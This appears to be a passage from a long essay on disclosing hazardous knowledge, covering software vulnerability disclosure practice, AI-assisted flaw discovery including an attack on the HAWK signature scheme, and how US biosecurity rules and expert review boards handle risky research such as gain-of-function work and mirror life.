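If a flaw is real, the finder and the maintainers have to decide who learns about it and when. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the maker of the product privately, and the public learns the details later. Curl's procedure in 2025 was typical:

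1. The finder sent a private report, which only curl's security team of seven experienced maintainers could read.
2. The team assessed it, which is known as triage. The members ran any test code, questioned the finder and dismissed most reports. They moved ordinary bugs to a public list.
3. If the flaw was a genuine vulnerability, the team and the finder agreed on what triggered it and what it could lead to. They rated its severity and wrote a first fix, which also tested whether they had understood the problem.
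4. The team released the corrected version and published the details.

Many finders set a deadline for publication, because a company could otherwise keep a flaw secret and never fix it. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates disclosures between finders and companies, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows an earlier or later date if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is especially serious or trivial, or if the fix requires changing an established standard. The centre may also decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

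Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw (Google Project Zero, 2019). If a company releases a fix within that time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. For example, if a company fixes a flaw on day 85, Project Zero publishes the details on day 115. If there is no fix by day 90, it publishes them then.

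Curl changed its procedure on 26 October 2026 because the team could no longer keep up. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone could help assess and fix them, and to report only more serious flaws privately. He admitted that this would give attackers slightly longer to use the minor flaws.

The new rule faces the evaluation regress, because finders must know how dangerous a flaw is before they can decide who may read about it. Curl lets anyone who is unsure ask in private. Stenberg sees little risk that others will post a serious flaw in public by mistake, because finders almost never understate a problem. That is a good reason to trust people who get credit for finding dangers, but a poor one to trust a scientist who wants to publish a result and would prefer it to be harmless.

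### Announcing an unnamed flaw

A fix doesn't protect people until they install it. Many products contain software from other companies, so a phone maker may have to get corrected software from a chip company, build it into its own system and send it to customers. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, calls the delay before the phone maker builds in the fix the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, Project Zero began a trial in July 2025 of announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it. The notices list the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but don't describe the flaw or provide any code.

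An obvious objection to the notices is that revealing that a flaw exists helps attackers decide where to look. Willis denied this. He argued that everyone already expects any moderately complex system to have flaws, so one more is neither surprising nor alarming. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Bruce Schneier wrote that he had mixed feelings about the policy.

Willis's argument depends on the size of the product. The first entries in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), the public list of notices, included two flaws in Windows and one in the Dolby Unified Decoder, a piece of audio software. Windows is so large that an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that it has a flaw. A decoder is much smaller and easier to search, and an attacker learns from the notice that a skilled team has just found a flaw there. Cheap AI scans have made that clue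 more useful since the trial began.

Stenberg gave a stronger clue about curl's memory flaw before it was fixed. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), he announced a week in advance that the next release would fix a high-severity flaw, only the third since 2021. He withheld all the details, but anyone can read curl's source code, so attackers had a week to look for a serious flaw they knew existed. The benefit was that organizations that depend on curl had a week to prepare for an urgent update.

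### Does public exploit code lead to attacks?

A published exploit saves an attacker the work of writing one. It also lets defenders test whether their systems are exposed and check that a fix works. The number of extra attacks it causes is hard to measure.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the flaws that received catalogue numbers in 2025. Many of these exploits were AI-written code that didn't work. That year VulnCheck also added 884 flaws to its list of those that attackers were known to have used, and about 420 of them had 2025 numbers. Even if all 420 had public exploit code, attackers were known to have used only about 4% of the flaws with such code.

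Most exploit code therefore seems to go unused, at least in its first year. That doesn't show how much the code helps attackers when they do use it. Measuring this would require comparing similar flaws with and without published code, which is hard because researchers tend to write exploits for the flaws that attackers would want anyway.

Attackers also exploit flaws without public code. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware, which locks a victim's data and demands money, first became known because attackers were already using them. About a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Published exploits cannot have started the attacks on the first group of flaws and probably played no part in those on the second.

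The average time to exploit supports this. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports Google's estimates of the mean time between the release of a fix and the first attack: 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2025. A negative number means attacks began before there was a fix, a pattern Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* describes as routine. In those cases the attackers learned nothing from the fix or from anyone's disclosure. The figure covers only exploited flaws, so it doesn't mean that attackers exploit the typical flaw a week before its fix.

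A fix can reveal a flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Bagnall (2026) says language models make it easier to turn a fix or an announcement into an exploit. He works on Samba, which lets different operating systems share files. Stenberg has noticed that whenever curl publishes fixes, an "army" of researchers feeds them to AI models to look for similar mistakes nearby.

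So far the attack figures have changed less than one might expect. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its being listed as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number exploited within 31 days stayed at roughly 200, while the number of published flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, according to The Next Web. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. These figures end in mid-2026 and exclude undetected attacks.

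### How soon will somebody else find it?

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until somebody else finds it. Two studies estimated how often this happens in 2017, before language models could find flaws. Researchers at RAND examined more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers, and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of about 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phones, and estimated that other people independently found 15 to 20% of them within a year.

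The two samples help explain the difference. People who stockpile exploits prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, while public records cover popular products that many people were searching for flaws at the same time. At a steady rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else would find a flaw during a 90-day deadline was only about 1.4%, so a finder in 2017 could reasonably expect the flaw to stay secret that long.

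That is no longer a safe assumption for flaws that AI tools can find. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, wrote that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while they were still secret. Greg KH (2026), a maintainer of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, says different groups report the same kernel flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall estimated that people report perhaps a third of Samba's valid security bugs more than once.

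These are maintainers' impressions, and nobody has yet repeated the 2017 studies with the same methods. Maintainers also see only the flaws that finders report to them. An attacker who discovers the same flaw keeps quiet, so the real rate of rediscovery could be higher. But the duplicate reports come mostly from people using similar tools, and a flaw that those tools miss may stay hidden as long as it would have in 2017.

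Some maintainers have concluded that they should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public. Handling flaws privately is also a burden. Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects with a 90-day limit on secrecy, described his processes as "bursting at the seams". Bagnall counters that a short period of secrecy is still useful even if other people know about the flaw, because it lets everyone who distributes the software release the fix on the same day, before low-skilled attackers can learn about the flaw from another distributor's update.

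Duplicate reports may also help with assessment. Bagnall noticed that valid reports often describe the same flaw, while each invalid one so far had been wrong in a different way. If that pattern holds, a second independent report is evidence that a flaw is real, even if nobody writes an exploit. It is weaker evidence when both finders used the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

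### The attack on HAWK

Cryptographers tested the norm of full disclosure on a system that nobody depended on. HAWK is a digital signature method, which lets a computer check who sent a message. It was designed to resist quantum computers and had reached the third round of NIST's contest to choose additional standards. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a better way to recover HAWK's secret keys. The company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found it in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher not expert in this branch of cryptography.

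The attack roughly halved HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, it cut the expected work of finding a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. The designers could have restored HAWK's original security by doubling the key size, but this would have reduced its efficiency, which was its main attraction.

Anthropic published the full method in a paper by Straznickas and Weis (2026), along with code that demonstrated the attack. The code ran in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that the designers had provided for this purpose. A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of the announcement, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after it, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company newsletter. The designers had more than those 17 hours to decide, because Anthropic had shown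 them the attack in June.

On the same day, Anthropic published an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. An attacker would need 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages of his own choosing, so nobody can ever run it. Mythos took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. For HAWK, a working exploit saved experts a lot of this work. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys, whereas the speed-up claimed for AES exists only on paper and might shrink once somebody works out every detail.

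Publishing that exploit did almost no harm because there were no HAWK signatures for anyone to forge. Withdrawing the design fixed the problem completely, though its designers lost their place in the contest. Other designers could study the attack at once. If websites had already been using HAWK, they would have needed time to replace it, as they do with the cryptography that the American government warned about in December 2026. In that case, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the methods.

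Secrecy might not have lasted long anyway. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. The university adds that a human reached similar results later that week. It is unclear whether this person knew of Claude's success, which would have made the search much more promising.

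### Where the conditions are missing

Exploiting a software flaw is an acceptable way to prove that it is serious mainly because people can repair software. Once users install a fix, the exploit is nearly harmless to them, so the dangerous knowledge the test created soon loses most of its value.

A deadline, however, is only useful if it puts pressure on somebody who can make the repair. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, a library that programs use to encrypt their connections, have announced that they will stop work on it in April 2027, and Stenberg thinks it unlikely that a new team will appear by then. If somebody proves in May 2027 that the library has a serious flaw, there may be nobody to tell in private and nobody to write the fix. Devices whose makers no longer send updates won't get a fix even when one exists.

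The tests are also easy to contain. A researcher can attack a copy of a program on an isolated computer, then erase the copy and start again. This is harder with a system that nobody can copy exactly, such as the controls of a particular power station, because testing the real equipment might cause the accident the researcher wanted to prevent.

Misjudging a flaw is usually not disastrous either. If curl's team rates a flaw too low, some users may be attacked, but the team can correct the rating and release another version. Few individual flaws could cause a catastrophe, so the team can publish minor ones and learn from the result.

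Biologists who study dangerous viruses have far fewer safeguards than software researchers. A researcher who altered a virus to prove that it could spread more easily would have made the dangerous virus, and a sealed laboratory reduces the risk of escape but does not remove it. No company could send everyone an update, either. Developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes many months at best, so a 90-day disclosure deadline would expire long before most of them were protected.

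## Can research be judged by its type instead of its content?

Reviewers can judge the proposal for an experiment instead of making a dangerous virus to assess it. They usually sort proposals by type, using criteria such as the microbe involved and the aim of the experiment, and stop or examine the risky types before anyone has a result. Biologists and their funders have used this method for about twenty years.

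### Seven kinds of experiment

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. It listed seven "experiments of concern" that it thought experts should review in advance. These were experiments that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful
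- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon

Publishing the list revealed little, since anyone who wanted a biological weapon would already have thought of making a disease deadlier or more contagious.

The American government based its rules for dual-use research (research that could be used for both good and harm) on this list. It dropped the item on weapons and added items on re-creating an extinct pathogen and on making people, animals or plants more susceptible to a disease. Under its policies of 2012 and 2014, an experiment needed special review only if it used one of 15 listed microbes and toxins and was likely to have one of the seven effects. Guidance in 2017 covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and a 2024 policy combined the earlier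 ones. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's rules, gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific.

### The rules in December 2026

In May 2025, just before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. He also told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. Several experts found the order so vague that it could stop research that was not very risky, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

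The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bars federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven effects and could seriously harm society. The effects are almost word for word those of 2012, but the policy now covers any microbe or toxin that can harm living things, food or the environment, instead of a list of 15. Research that only risks causing one of the effects can go ahead if an independent board finds that it falls outside the ban.

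The National Institutes of Health, which funds most American medical research, announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until it issued its own requirements. The policy gives agencies until 17 November to send guidance to universities in one passage and until mid-January 2027 in another. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still advised researchers to watch for the guidance.

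The policy controls federal money. It does not make the research illegal, and a general ban would need a new law. Universities that receive federal money must also report similar work that others pay for.

Under the old rules, a reviewer could tell from a proposal whether the research involved a listed microbe. An experiment's effects are harder to check. The proposal normally shows what the experiment "seeks", but nobody knows what it "achieves" until it is over. Judging a "substantial risk" means predicting the result, which is possible for some experiments but not for others. The new rules therefore cover more kinds of research by relying more on facts that reviewers don't have.

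Because research can produce surprises, the policy requires scientists to keep checking their work. If it may have come under the ban, they must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. This can prevent further experiments, but by then the team already knows the result.

The scientist applying for funding makes the first judgement. If the project looks risky, a university committee of at least five experts examines it, then the funding agency and the independent board do. The proposals most likely to contain a dangerous idea therefore get the most readers. If the scientist declares the project harmless, few outsiders may look closely, though the board can audit up to 25% of such declarations each year.

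### Harmless work caught, dangerous work missed

Because dangerous projects are rare, even a fairly accurate category will contain mostly harmless ones. Suppose that five of 1,000 proposals are dangerous, and that a category includes four of those five and 5% of the rest. The category contains about 54 proposals, of which 50 are harmless, and misses one dangerous proposal. If officials widen the category until it includes all five dangerous proposals and 20% of the others, they have to examine about 200 harmless ones.

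The 2025 pause seems to have caught many projects of this kind. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, the pause stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the paused work was on antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. A tuberculosis experiment is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic, though a few of the tuberculosis projects may have deserved a closer look because drug-resistant tuberculosis is a serious disease.

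ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, calls the new policy "a single, clear standard". But Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought its purpose was to discourage infectious disease research in general. The policy could have that effect whatever its purpose, because a scientist who fails to recognize and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the safest response is to choose another subject.

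The American Society for Microbiology objected that stopping whole categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should pay for safer laboratories and better training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Those measures would reduce the risk of an accident but would not stop anyone from misusing a published result.

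Judging research by its type also misses dangerous work. In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse numbers published a study of the mousepox virus. They had added a gene that affects the immune system, and the altered virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result suggested that someone might be able to make smallpox resist its vaccine too.

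The 2012 rules would not have covered the mousepox study, because mousepox was not among the 15 listed microbes and toxins. The 2026 policy might have covered it, even though the virus itself threatened only mice, because the policy's definition of serious harm to society can include an information hazard. But the researchers weren't trying to defeat a vaccine, so a reviewer would have had to foresee that they might. Lewis and colleagues report that another group at the same institution thought the outcome could have been predicted. Unless reviewers had also predicted it, the policy would have applied only after the mice had died.

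The 2026 policy also deliberately leaves out the use of computers to design new biological agents, provided that the researchers do not plan to make them and that no country or institution on a government list of concern takes part. This is reasonable where accidents are concerned, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. But where the danger lies in a genetic sequence, the design is already a data hazard, because an attacker could use it to make the agent. The policy sets up a group of officials to monitor such work.

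### Questions about a particular result

Lewis, Gronvall and colleagues accept lists as a prompt for extra caution but doubt that anyone can clearly separate risky biology from the rest. They suggest rules of thumb for judging how hazardous a particular piece of information is, some of which a reviewer can apply before the work begins.

Reviewers first consider how much capacity for harm the information adds to what is already widely available. They can find out what is public without doing the experiment, but they have to predict the result to know what it would add. If experts could have predicted the mousepox result, they could also have rated it beforehand, but then the paper added less new information. The test matters most for results that nobody could have predicted, because they may add a great deal, but nobody can rate those results in advance.

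Another test is whether the information is the hardest missing part of what someone would need to cause harm. If a weapon requires five discoveries, publishing the fifth when the other four are public is extremely dangerous, while publishing a second when only one is public does much less harm. The hardest part may also be a practical skill or a widely useful technique, which a list of alarming experiments would leave out.

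A reviewer can use this test without having the result if the proposal names the problem it is meant to solve. But somebody must work out the whole route to the weapon to know which piece is hardest, and a document describing that route could help an attacker more than most single experiments. The committee that sorted the secrets of the atomic bomb project in 1945 faced a similar problem and advised against showing reviewers its complete list.

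Lewis and colleagues also ask whether information could replace something that a malicious person lacks, such as money or equipment. This is easier to judge in advance, because a scientist who hopes to make a procedure cheaper or simpler usually says so in the proposal. However, much useful biotechnology has the same aim, so the test also flags a lot of harmless work.

Their advice to consider future trends doesn't depend on the result either. A pathogen's published genome becomes more dangerous as long stretches of DNA get cheaper to make, and a journal cannot make the genome secret again ten years later.

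Reviewers compare the worst plausible misuse with the benefits to decide whom the information would help. They can often estimate the worst case from the type of research. In the mousepox case, that was the release of a vaccine-resistant smallpox, which could threaten civilization. The benefits are harder to foresee. Some experts thought the mousepox paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough. The paper also prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

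If reviewers remain unsure, Lewis and colleagues recommend caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. They add that information which clarifies the size of a hazard is therefore very valuable. These two points can conflict, since a cautious reviewer may refuse the experiment that would provide this information.

### Botulinum toxin H

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is among the most poisonous substances known. In 2013 two papers described what seemed to be a new type, called H. They reported that its gene differed substantially from those of the seven known types and that existing antitoxins did not neutralize it.

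Authors normally deposit genetic sequences in a public database, but the researchers asked the journal for permission to publish without doing so. The journal agreed because nobody yet had an antitoxin for the new type of toxin. This seemed a careful way to separate the dangerous data from the rest of the discovery, since the public learned that the toxin existed but not how to make it.

But researchers needed access to the toxin and its sequence to develop an antitoxin or check whether one was needed. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the bacterium, they found that the toxin resembled a hybrid of types A and F, and that the existing antitoxin for type A neutralized it. Secrecy had kept the earlier mistake from being corrected for about two years. The laboratories published their results in a paper dated 2016.

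The researchers had evidence for their claim, and their caution was reasonable if the claim was true. They had judged the content of their discovery as well as its type, but they judged it wrongly, and withholding the sequence made the error harder to find. Lewis and colleagues think wider disclosure might have done more good than harm. They think the worst case was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe, because past weapons programmes had struggled to spread even very poisonous toxins.

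The authors could instead have given the sequence and the bacteria at once to a few laboratories able to test the antitoxins. More people would have learned the secret, but far fewer than through a public database. In a commentary on the case, Paul Keim warned that it is unethical to hold back competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives. Outsiders have trouble detecting such motives because a scientist may refuse to share either to protect a lead or to protect the public.

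### Mirror life

A group of scientists went further in December 2024 and warned against mirror bacteria, which nobody had made. Many of the molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves. DNA is built from right-handed sugars, and proteins are built from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have the same structure as an ordinary one, but with every such molecule reversed.

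The group had 38 authors in nine countries, according to JCVI, an American genomics institute. They published an article in *Science* and a technical report of about 300 pages. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Molecules usually have to fit together to affect one another, and reversing one of them spoils the fit. As the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala, one of the authors, put it to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, "My left glove won’t fit my right hand."
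2. Immune systems recognize and attack bacteria largely through such fits, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium.
3. The viruses and microscopic predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either.
4. It could therefore spread through the environment and cause disease, crop failures and extinctions.

Mirror bacteria are a favourable case for judging research by type, because their supposed danger comes from their defining feature, the reversed molecules that every mirror bacterium would have, whatever its species. But the danger of an altered flu virus depends on exactly what the researchers changed.

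The authors also had some evidence from molecules that chemists can already make. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* explains that the body's enzymes quickly break down ordinary molecules but not their mirror versions, so researchers hope to turn some mirror molecules into longer-lasting drugs. Mirror proteins also seem less likely to provoke an immune response. These findings support the second step of the argument, and researchers obtained them without making an organism. They are weaker evidence for the fourth step, since a bacterium that escapes attack still has to feed, grow and compete.

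### Whether to publish the warning

The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* discusses early on whether publication might itself be hazardous and why its authors went ahead. They had a good case. The idea was already public, and scientists had first warned against it in 1992. According to *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, several of the authors had once hoped to create mirror bacteria. A private warning would have missed other scientists with the same ambition, who might have kept working towards the organism without knowing the risk.

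The puzzle test from Lewis and colleagues also favours publication. An attacker who read the warning would learn that mirror bacteria might be a terrible weapon, but would still face problems that the best laboratories could not solve. The warning estimated that the capability was at least ten years away. That leaves time to agree on limits, although an attacker can keep the idea for that long too. A long report on feasibility can also show an attacker which pieces of the puzzle are missing.

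### Objections

Some scientists think the group has taken speculation too far. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, said in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be viable, competitive or stable outside carefully controlled conditions. Another expert in the article did not take the threat seriously because no one had come close to making mirror life.

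The second objection is about timing, and the authors agree that the danger is not imminent. They want to stop the work while it is still far from succeeding. Robinson's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns whether the organism would be dangerous at all. Michael Kay, a biochemist and one of the authors, conceded in IFLScience's *What Are Mirror Bacteria and Are They a Threat to Humanity* that they lacked the information to estimate the risk definitively.

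Only making a mirror bacterium could fully settle whether the warning is right, and if it is, making one could be catastrophic. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse conclude that "it is best not to find out". Their conclusion is persuasive because most of the known benefits come from mirror molecules, which researchers can make without creating an organism. It would be less persuasive if a ban meant giving up a major treatment, since people can present a frightening case against many things that nobody has made.

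### Where to stop

The authors recommended prohibiting research that aims to create mirror bacteria but continuing to study the risks. They planned meetings for 2025 in France, Britain and Singapore to examine their findings. According to Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, no research group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism now, although the EU, the United States and China had all funded projects on mirror life, some as recently as 2019.

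The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The restriction is in a footnote to the first of the seven effects, which is making a biological agent more harmful. Officials had to add the footnote because the list, written in 2012, did not mention mirror life, and building an organism from scratch fits poorly under making an existing one more harmful. By September 2026, no government had passed a law against such research, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it.

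In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. Detection would help people respond to a release but would not give them a treatment.

Most of the argument is now about research that is not meant to create mirror life. At the end of 2025, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which coordinates work on the risks, warned that other kinds of bioscience might make a mirror organism possible by accident. Some chemists make mirror molecules as drugs, and some biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board noted that laboratories had already made several basic mirror parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and that further progress could let more people attempt the whole organism. A reviewer who checked these projects against the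 American footnote would approve them all, because none is meant to create a mirror organism.

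## What happens when a few trusted experts do the judging?

When the type of research isn't enough to tell how dangerous a result is, somebody has to read the result. Institutions usually choose a few people they trust and hope the idea doesn't spread beyond them. Three American review systems show how much the powers of such a group can vary.

| | Patent secrecy review | NSA review of cryptography papers | Biosecurity board, 2011–12 |
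|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the idea | Patent Office screeners, then a government agency | NSA staff | 18 voting members, with outside experts and officials |
| What they can order | Silence, under threat of prison | Nothing | Nothing |
| Result | 6,543 orders in force in fiscal 2025 | About 46 papers by 1982, two of them with problems | Advice to withhold methods, then to publish |

### Inventors under orders

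Patent applications contain many data hazards, because American law requires inventors to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, Patent Office staff screen applications and refer worrying ones to an agency such as the Navy. If the agency's head thinks publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. Some orders only restrict exports, while others forbid all disclosure.

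The first group of readers is a few dozen of about 10,000 employees, according to a former commissioner quoted in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). The article also puts the number of new orders at about 50 a year, out of 600,000 applications. The Patent Office's own figures, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, range from 45 in fiscal 2020 to 356 in 2024, when 6,471 orders were in force. *Your patent sucks*, a video about the system, gives a total of 6,543 for 2025 and says 18 private inventors received orders that year. Most of the other orders concern work by the government or its contractors.

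*Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains that a private inventor may not see a secrecy order coming because the list of sensitive subjects is classified. The last readable version, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable boats. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but they may not know what they have to rebut. They can also ask for compensation, a right that a congressional committee called "more illusory than real" in 1980. Two inventors who sued the Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

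Even an order backed by the threat of prison may come too late. Nestor points out that inventors can publish their work up to a year before they apply and still get a patent. Someone who doesn't want a patent never has to show the invention to the Patent Office.

### Cryptographers who could say no

George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, was one of the private inventors who received a secrecy order. The order threatened him with two years in prison and gave no reasons. Officials withdrew it in June 1978 after public protests, but the NSA still worried about what university cryptographers might publish.

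*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the compromise reached by a study group of nine, including Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group considered requiring cryptographers to submit their papers for review but decided against compulsion, partly because it felt unable to judge whether secrecy was necessary. Its members had no security clearances and had not asked for any, so they could not see the secrets that might have justified the requirement.

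They recommended instead that authors send papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who objected could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or accept the result. By 1982 the NSA had seen about 46 papers and found problems in two, and it resolved those problems with the authors. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reported that the system was still running, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research.

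A law review note, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, nevertheless judged the system a failure. The figures fit either view, since an author with a dangerous result could choose not to submit it. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would get through, because a journal's referees would read it at the same time as the agency. Wallerstein also warned that cryptography was an unusually easy case, because the field had a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and an agency that understood them.

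Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one.

### Why the biosecurity board changed its mind

In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the American government, read two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu.

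The board wanted people to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, because nobody had been sure of this until then. It therefore proposed publishing that finding but withholding the method. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) announced on 20 December that the health department had asked the authors and journals to leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The request was not binding. The government also promised to set up a secure way to give those details to people who needed them.

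On 29 and 30 March 2012 the board met again and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons. In February the researchers had presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting, and had then rewritten their papers. The majority now thought the mutations described did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. New data from the field also suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for a pandemic.

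The board had also come to see more harm in secrecy. Preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing information, and the board feared that others would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be holding back something useful. The secure channel promised in December still did not exist, so in practice the board had to choose between showing the methods to everyone and keeping them from the health officials who might use them.

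The six dissenters read the same paper by Fouchier but concluded that it did describe airborne viruses about as harmful as the original strain, and that someone could misuse the information soon. They also doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of it. The Secretary of Health accepted the majority's advice on 20 April, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, thought the process had produced the result. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), published by the centre he directs, summarizes a letter in which he accused NIH officials of planning a one-sided meeting. He wrote that the experts who explained how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and that the classified security briefing was close to useless. An NIH official replied that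 Osterholm had misunderstood some facts and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

The new evidence is enough to explain the vote on Kawaoka's paper, which Osterholm himself supported. His complaint is stronger for Fouchier's paper, where the decision depended on technical judgements that security specialists could not easily check. NIH was also unlikely to look neutral, since it had paid for the research and its staff organized the meeting.

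### How many readers are too many?

In the worked example from the section on valuing information, a perfect assessment was worth 19 units if nothing leaked, and stopped being worthwhile once the chance of a leak passed 38%. If each reviewer independently has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of n reviewers leaks is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Reviewers | Chance of a leak | Value of the assessment |
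|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 18.0 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.9 |
| 18 | 30.5% | 3.8 |
| 23 | 37.2% | 0.4 |
| 24 | 38.4% | −0.2 |

With more than 23 readers, the expected harm from a leak therefore outweighs the benefit of the assessment. A board of 18 could consult only five others, and the biosecurity board also consulted health officials, flu experts, journal editors and security specialists. If the possible harm is 100,000 units instead of 1,000, even one reader with a 2% chance of leaking is too many. To justify 23 readers, each would need a chance of leaking below about one in 6,000.

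Leaks are unlikely to be independent, however. If the only danger is that someone breaks into the one computer holding the file, the chance of a leak is 2% however many people read it, and the formula overstates the risk. But people may take less care with a secret that many others know. If a larger group doubles each member's chance of leaking to 4%, the limit falls to 11 people. The organizers also presumably invite the people they trust most first, so the twentieth reader may be more likely to leak than the second.

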